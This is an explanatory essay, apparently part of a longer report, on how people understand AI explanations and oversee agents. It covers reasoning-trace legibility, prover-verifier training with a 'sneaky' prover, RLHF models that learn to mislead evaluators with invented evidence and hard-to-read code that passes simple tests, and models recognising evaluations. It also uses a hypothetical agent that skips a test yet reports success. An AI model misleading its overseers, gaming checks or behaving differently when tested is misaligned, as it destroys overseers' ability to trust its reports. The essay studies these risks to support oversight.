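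People already have expectations about an AI before they read an explanation of it, and the explanation has to build on or correct them. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) argues that good teamwork requires people to develop a theory of the AI's mind, just as it requires AI systems to understand people.

An AI nicknamed Vicki answered questions about images by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. It had some strange habits. For example, when asked about the colour of the grass in a picture with no grass, it might name the picture's main colour. People who knew nothing about Vicki expected it to be right 75% of the time, but it was right only 62% of the time.

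In the main experiment, each participant saw one question, such as "What time is it?", with 100 different images. For the first 50, some participants received feedback after each prediction, learning either Vicki's answer or whether Vicki was right. All participants then made predictions for the other 50. Those who had received feedback predicted Vicki's exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for those who hadn't. Always naming Vicki's most common answer would have scored 31%, so the participants who received feedback had learned more than that answer. Feedback also improved predictions of whether Vicki would be right, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points from about 63%.

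Besides feedback, some participants received explanations showing Vicki's confidence or the parts of the image and question that had most affected its answer. None of these explanations led to a statistically significant improvement in participants' predictions. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

They also tried training people on groups of 4 to 16 images for which Vicki had given the same answer. This made the answers easier to guess during training, where people scored 69% instead of 49%. But in the final test, which used single images, they scored only 42%, compared with 51% for people who had trained on single images.

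Only 28 people took part in the comparison of feedback with no feedback, and Vicki was far simpler than a modern chatbot. An engineer couldn't learn everything about her agent from 50 examples, but she might learn more from a record of what it did in similar situations than from its explanation of why it skipped one test.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, theorize how people combine an explanation with what they already expect. They propose that people initially assume an AI will judge things as they would, much as people do with each other according to simulation theory. When people see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given.

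The researchers tested this with 89 photographs and an image classifier that had mislabelled 59 of them. Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen. Some also saw a map of the parts of the photograph that had most influenced its choice. When the labels were "toaster" and "quill", people leaned towards "toaster" until they saw the map.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI said "toaster" and a 30% chance that it said "quill". She then sees a map that she would be four times as likely to give as a reason for "quill". By Bayes' rule, her confidence in "quill" becomes

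(0.3 × 4) ÷ (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.2 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 63%

Yang and colleagues estimated the starting expectations from people who hadn't seen the maps. They asked other people to outline the parts of each photograph that mattered for each label, to find out what explanations people would give. Their formula's predictions had a rank correlation of .86 with the participants' answers across the photographs.

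This helps explain how a reader can misread an accurate explanation. If the AI relied on a part of the picture that she would associate with "toaster", but used it to conclude "quill", the map will lead her towards the wrong answer. The theory covers only choices between labels for images, and these studies did not test whether it describes how people read a chatbot's written explanations.

### Choosing the questions and the readers

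A tester has to decide how much to change each question. If the changes are too small, readers may do well by always predicting the same answer as before. In Hong and Roth's study, people were already right 82% of the time about questions that changed only a word like "all" or "some", so the explanations had little room to help. The set should mix changes that alter the model's answer with changes that don't.

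If the changes are too large, the test measures more than the quality of the explanation. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader needs to know what the model believes about dollar bills, which the explanation never mentioned. Random edits can also produce cases that make no sense, such as a patient with contradictory medical details.

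Some questions should cover cases where the model does something readers wouldn't expect. People who assume that an AI thinks as they do can predict it well without an explanation whenever they are right. For example, asking whether the engineer's agent reports a failed test would reveal little if the engineer would report it too.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run of a model as decisive. The tester can ask each changed question many times, as the August study did with its 30 replies, and score readers on how well they predict what the model usually does.

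The readers should resemble the people who will use the explanations. Hong and Roth's participants were university students, most of whom used language models often. A separate group should make the second prediction without an explanation, to show how much people improve just by trying again. Another group could see examples of the model's past answers instead, since an explanation may not be worth reading if it improves predictions less than a few examples do.

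AI judges make it practical to test thousands of explanations, but they can't simply replace people. In the January study, their yes-or-no predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their predictions also reflect their own knowledge and biases, such as a tendency to expect too many answers to change. An explanation can help a weak judge and mislead a strong one, so two AI judges may disagree about whether it is good.

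Mayne and colleagues and Pres and colleagues obtained their favourable results using only AI predictors. A sensible next step would be to use such predictors to select promising explanations, then test those explanations on people under the same rules. Before and after reading the agent's explanation, the engineer could predict whether the agent will run every test under next week's deadline, then check what it does.

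## Judging what this means for human oversight

The engineer can't always wait a week to see whether her predictions about the agent come true. She often has to approve its work today, with only its report and perhaps its reasoning trace to go on, so she must be able to follow what it writes. It also matters how the agent uses its representation of her beliefs, if it has one.

### Why reasoning traces can be hard to follow

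A model doesn't write its reasoning trace for a reader, even though the trace looks like an explanation. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. A step that helps the model reach the answer raises the reward even if no person could follow it, and leaving out a step that only a reader would need doesn't lower the reward.

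Models learn from human writing first, so their reasoning starts out fairly readable, but rewarding correct answers doesn't keep it readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. They had the most trouble with problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

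In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the reasoning traces that help models most are also the easiest for people to understand. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using four kinds of traces: DeepSeek R1's raw traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of them, and correct traces that a program built from the relevant facts. The raw traces produced the most accurate answers in three of the four models.

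The researchers then asked 100 people to read five examples each and rate them from 1 to 5. Each person saw only one kind of reasoning.

| What people rated | Raw R1 traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding was it? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
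| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The raw traces were the best training material overall but the hardest to read. The program's traces were the easiest to follow but among the least useful for training. Participants rated how easy the reasoning felt to follow, but they weren't asked to find mistakes in it. The study also measured how useful a trace was for training other models, which may differ from its usefulness to the model that wrote it.

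Bhambri and colleagues recommend keeping the traces for the models' own use and writing separate explanations for people. A summary is easier to read, but an overseer who sees only the summary can't tell whether it leaves out an important step. The developers of many leading models give outside users only summaries of the traces.

### Measuring legibility to a weaker model

The overseer may also be a weaker AI system, since people can't read everything that a large number of agents write. In March 2026 Roytburg and colleagues measured how useful reasoning traces are to such systems. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models, which had worked on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Their method has four steps:

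1. Choose problems that all the reasoning models answered correctly.
2. Give a weaker model the problem and the first part of a trace.
3. Let the weaker model continue the reasoning, and record whether it reaches the right answer.
4. Repeat this with longer and longer parts of the trace, and average the results.

If a(x) is the weaker model's accuracy after it has seen x per cent of the trace, and X is the set of percentages tested, the score is

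transfer utility = (1 ÷ |X|) × Σ a(x), summed over every x in X

Suppose the weaker model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 50% after half, 80% after three quarters and 100% at the end. The score is 62.5%. A trace that skips the intermediate steps and gives the answer only at the end might produce 20%, 20%, 20% and 100%, for a score of 40%. Both traces end with the right answer, but the first gives a reader more useful information before the end.

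Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between reasoning models' accuracy and their transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, answering 81% of the questions correctly, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second for transfer utility despite being eighth for accuracy. The researchers conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weaker ones.

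The full ranking is more mixed. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 was among the top four on both. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its legibility, and an overseer has to measure legibility separately.

Longer traces generally scored higher, but they are also harder for people to read. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average, about eight times as many as Gemma-3-12B. Length didn't explain everything, because the ranking stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for it. The ranking also stayed similar when they cut off each trace before the answer first appeared, so the weaker models weren't merely copying the answer.

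For oversight, the more important question is whether a weaker model can tell when the reasoning is wrong. The researchers collected traces with natural mistakes, and had a larger model plant mistakes in others. They then asked weaker models to judge whether each trace was correct. The results differed by subject:

- **Maths:** The weaker models judged traces better when the model that wrote them had high transfer utility. For natural mistakes, Phi-3-Mini's F₁ score for spotting wrong traces was 0.80 with Kimi-K2 and 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B.
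- **Logic puzzles:** With planted mistakes, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms. It didn't help Phi-3-Mini find more of the mistakes.
- **Science questions:** Any benefit disappeared once the researchers took length into account.

A small model can redo a step of arithmetic, but it can't confirm a chemistry fact it never learned. Similarly, when the engineer reads that the agent skipped a test because a server was down, she can understand the explanation, but she has to check the server's records to find out whether it is true.

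The study included no human readers and none of the leading closed models. Its results are also correlational, so they don't show that making a model's reasoning more legible would make its mistakes easier to catch.

### Training a model so that others can check it

Kirchner and colleagues had already tried to train for legibility in 2024, with a method called prover-verifier training. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judges them. Ideally, the prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. The verifier should also reject every wrong solution, even from an equally capable prover that is trying to fool it. Neural networks can't meet these conditions perfectly, so the researchers aimed to come close. They repeated these steps over several rounds:

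1. Train a verifier to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. Tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Reward it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it is helpful, and with wrong ones when it is sneaky.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and train a fresh verifier.

Let m be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's attempts at that problem. The version of the reward that worked best was:

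- m, if m is positive and the solution suits the prover's role;
- −m, if m is positive but the solution doesn't suit the role;
- −1, if m is zero or negative.

The sneaky prover needed more training each round to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people with the same 45-second limit became faster and better at judging its solutions, although the training had used only an AI verifier. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often correct, but it was less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

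People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also needs problems with known answers, such as those in school maths, and a long software project has few of these.

Much of the later work that Roytburg and colleagues review measures legibility without training for it, for example by asking people or an AI judge whether a trace is readable. They mention one training method, from Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues in 2026, that uses the transfer of reasoning between models. It improved the models' abilities, but its effect on legibility is unknown. Roytburg and colleagues suggest adding legibility to the reward and combining their measure with prover-verifier training, but they haven't tried either. They also tested three reward models, which score a model's output during training. Among correct answers, the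 scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility, so training on them probably wouldn't make reasoning more legible.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting the model reason however it likes, then having it write a separate proof for the reader. This makes sense for maths, where a reader can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. It works less well when an engineer asks why an agent skipped a test, because a separate account may not reflect the agent's actual reasoning.

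### What a model could do with a picture of its overseer

Prover-verifier training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool. One reason, Kirchner and colleagues suggest, may be that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, the prover's ability to model the verifier made the prover harder to check.

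The same kind of knowledge could also make a model easier to oversee. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, describes both opportunities and risks. A user who types "Help me file my tax return" may want an adviser, help with the form, or a lesson about taxes, and a model that can infer which she wants will serve her better. It could also explain its actions in as much detail as she needs.

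An overseer could gain even more from an agent that anticipates how she will interpret its reports. For example, an engineer might take the true sentence "The build succeeded" to mean that every test ran. An agent that foresaw this could first tell her that a test was skipped. A legible trace can't replace this help, because she would have to know what to look for in it.

The same ability could also cause harm, because an agent that can foresee what the engineer will misunderstand can also foresee what she won't notice. Street cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to users who seem less able to judge them. These users would have trouble discovering this, since they see only the answers they receive. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) includes more targeted deception of both users and evaluators among the risks of advanced theory of mind.

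A model might also please people at their own expense without lying. Street describes a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for her community but prefers answers that don't challenge her political biases. Similarly, the engineer might welcome a reassuring report late on a Friday, even though she would much rather learn about the skipped test than release a broken program.

Keeping a model's theory of mind weak would not make it safe, because a model that misunderstands its user can also cause harm. Street imagines a model that mistakes a user's complaints about his boss for a wish to resign and sends a resignation letter.

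The two sides agree about what the ability makes possible but disagree about what a model will use it for. That depends on what the model's training has rewarded, which a theory-of-mind score can't show. The benefits are also easier to see than the harms. A report that anticipates the engineer's questions will impress her whether the agent is trying to inform her or to reassure her, so her satisfaction is poor evidence of the agent's aim.

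### When training rewards approval

Developers often train chatbots by collecting people's judgements of their answers, training a reward model to imitate those judgements, and then training the chatbot to score well with it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to people's ability to spot mistakes. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

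In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

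The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests. They chose this because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

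| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers and programs were correct hardly more often. With the first reward, people's judgements became less accurate than a coin toss. People spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless.

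The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read but often passed every test the evaluators came up with. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. Yet the evaluator found the mistake only in the original model's program, which was easier to read.

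Models can learn to mislead people in this way without theory of mind. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the programming model's reward involved no human judgements, so it only had to learn what kind of program passes simple tests. Natural selection produces moths that birds overlook in much the same way, although the moths know nothing about birds. The result also fits the finding that o3 could persuade people while rarely asking what they knew or wanted. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the main cause.

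The experiment doesn't rule out that the models had also learned something about their readers. To find out, researchers could tell a model who will check its work. If its mistakes are easy to spot in the code when the checker only runs tests, but hard to spot when the checker reads the code, the model is adapting to the checker. If its mistakes are the same for everyone, it probably just has a persuasive habit.

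Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe on the model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing. Perhaps a model that has only picked up a persuasive habit has no internal sign of deception. An overseer who looked only for an intention to deceive could therefore miss answers that are just as misleading without one.

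A model that represents its overseer could respond to the same reward more selectively. For example, Xiao and colleagues' model got better at fooling an attacker once it learned to identify what the attacker knew.

### When the model recognises a test

An overseer can check a model by putting it in an invented situation and watching what it does. The result is hard to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that works out what the testers want to see is using theory of mind, but a model may also recognise a test just because the scenario looks artificial.

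Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the result as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

In 2026, developers and government evaluators found that newer models often recognise when they are being tested. Where evaluators compared them with earlier models, the newer models generally did so more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that Astra frequently considered whether its surroundings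 were simulated. However, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored more than its immediate predecessor in some of OpenAI's evaluations and less in others.

Model size may be part of the reason. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes on 15 open models and found that larger ones distinguished more clearly between tests and ordinary use (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*).

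To see what this does to a good test result, suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that her agent is unreliable about reporting skipped tests. She arranges a trial in which one test can't run. A reliable agent will always report this. An unreliable one will report it 30% of the time if it doesn't recognise the trial, and always if it does. The agent reports the skipped test, and Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is unreliable anyway:

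| How often an unreliable agent recognises the trial | Chance that it passes | Chance that an agent that passed is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 7% |
| Half the time | 65% | 14% |
| Always | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, she has learned nothing from the trial. OpenAI therefore suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like tests it saw during training. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, partly because the testing period was short.

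A bad result can also be less informative when the model suspects it is being tested. The AI Security Institute saw Astra misbehave in simulations, but couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that they were simulations had affected its behavior. If Astra misbehaved only when it correctly judged that it was in a simulation, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation.

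Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor redo tasks from its employees' past coding sessions. After OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had voiced suspicion of a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. This is some evidence that suspecting a test wasn't the only reason Astra behaved better, though it doesn't cover suspicions that the models never wrote down. However, OpenAI states in a separate research post that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

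More realistic tests help reduce how often models suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered this possibility. But it is hard to make a test fully realistic. Astra voiced suspicion of being tested in 9.6% of the sessions OpenAI replayed, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, even though the replays began with real work. An overseer should therefore also check random samples of the agent's finished ordinary work, which contain no artificial scenario for it to recognise.

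### Judging a particular system

An overseer deciding how far to trust a system's explanations needs to judge its theory of mind and its honesty separately. The most useful evidence of theory of mind is whether the system volunteers information that people lack. To judge honesty, she can compare the system's reports with facts she already knows, especially unwelcome ones. OpenAI, for example, gives models a task that would normally require a search, disables the search tool, and checks whether the model's final message discloses this.

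| Theory of mind | Honesty | What to expect from its explanations | Checks that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reliable | They are sincere, but may leave out what she needs or bury it | Ask direct questions, and require a complete list of what the system did and didn't do |
| Strong | Reliable | They are likely to put the important things first, but the system can still be wrong about the facts or about her | Ask what it assumes she knows, and compare a sample of its claims with the records |
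| Weak | Unreliable | They may be wrong and still convincing, especially if its training rewarded approval | Run more thorough tests than a hurried person would, and use experts who have enough time |
| Strong | Unreliable | They deserve little weight, however clear they are, because the system may fit them to what she can check | Use records that it can't edit, make random checks, and compare what it tells different overseers |

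An overseer can't tell the two kinds of strong system apart by reading their explanations, because both kinds may give explanations that are clear and well suited to her. Until she has independent evidence that a system is honest, she should use the checks in the last row.

The same system may belong in different rows for different jobs. An agent might report its test results accurately but give unreliable accounts of its own reasons, and the two kinds of report need different checks. The engineer can see from the test log that a test didn't run. To find out why the agent skipped it, she could change one circumstance at a time, such as the deadline or the state of the server, and see whether the agent skips the test again. If she has access to the model's activations, probes may add evidence, but as Wen's experiment showed, a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the explanation is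 true.
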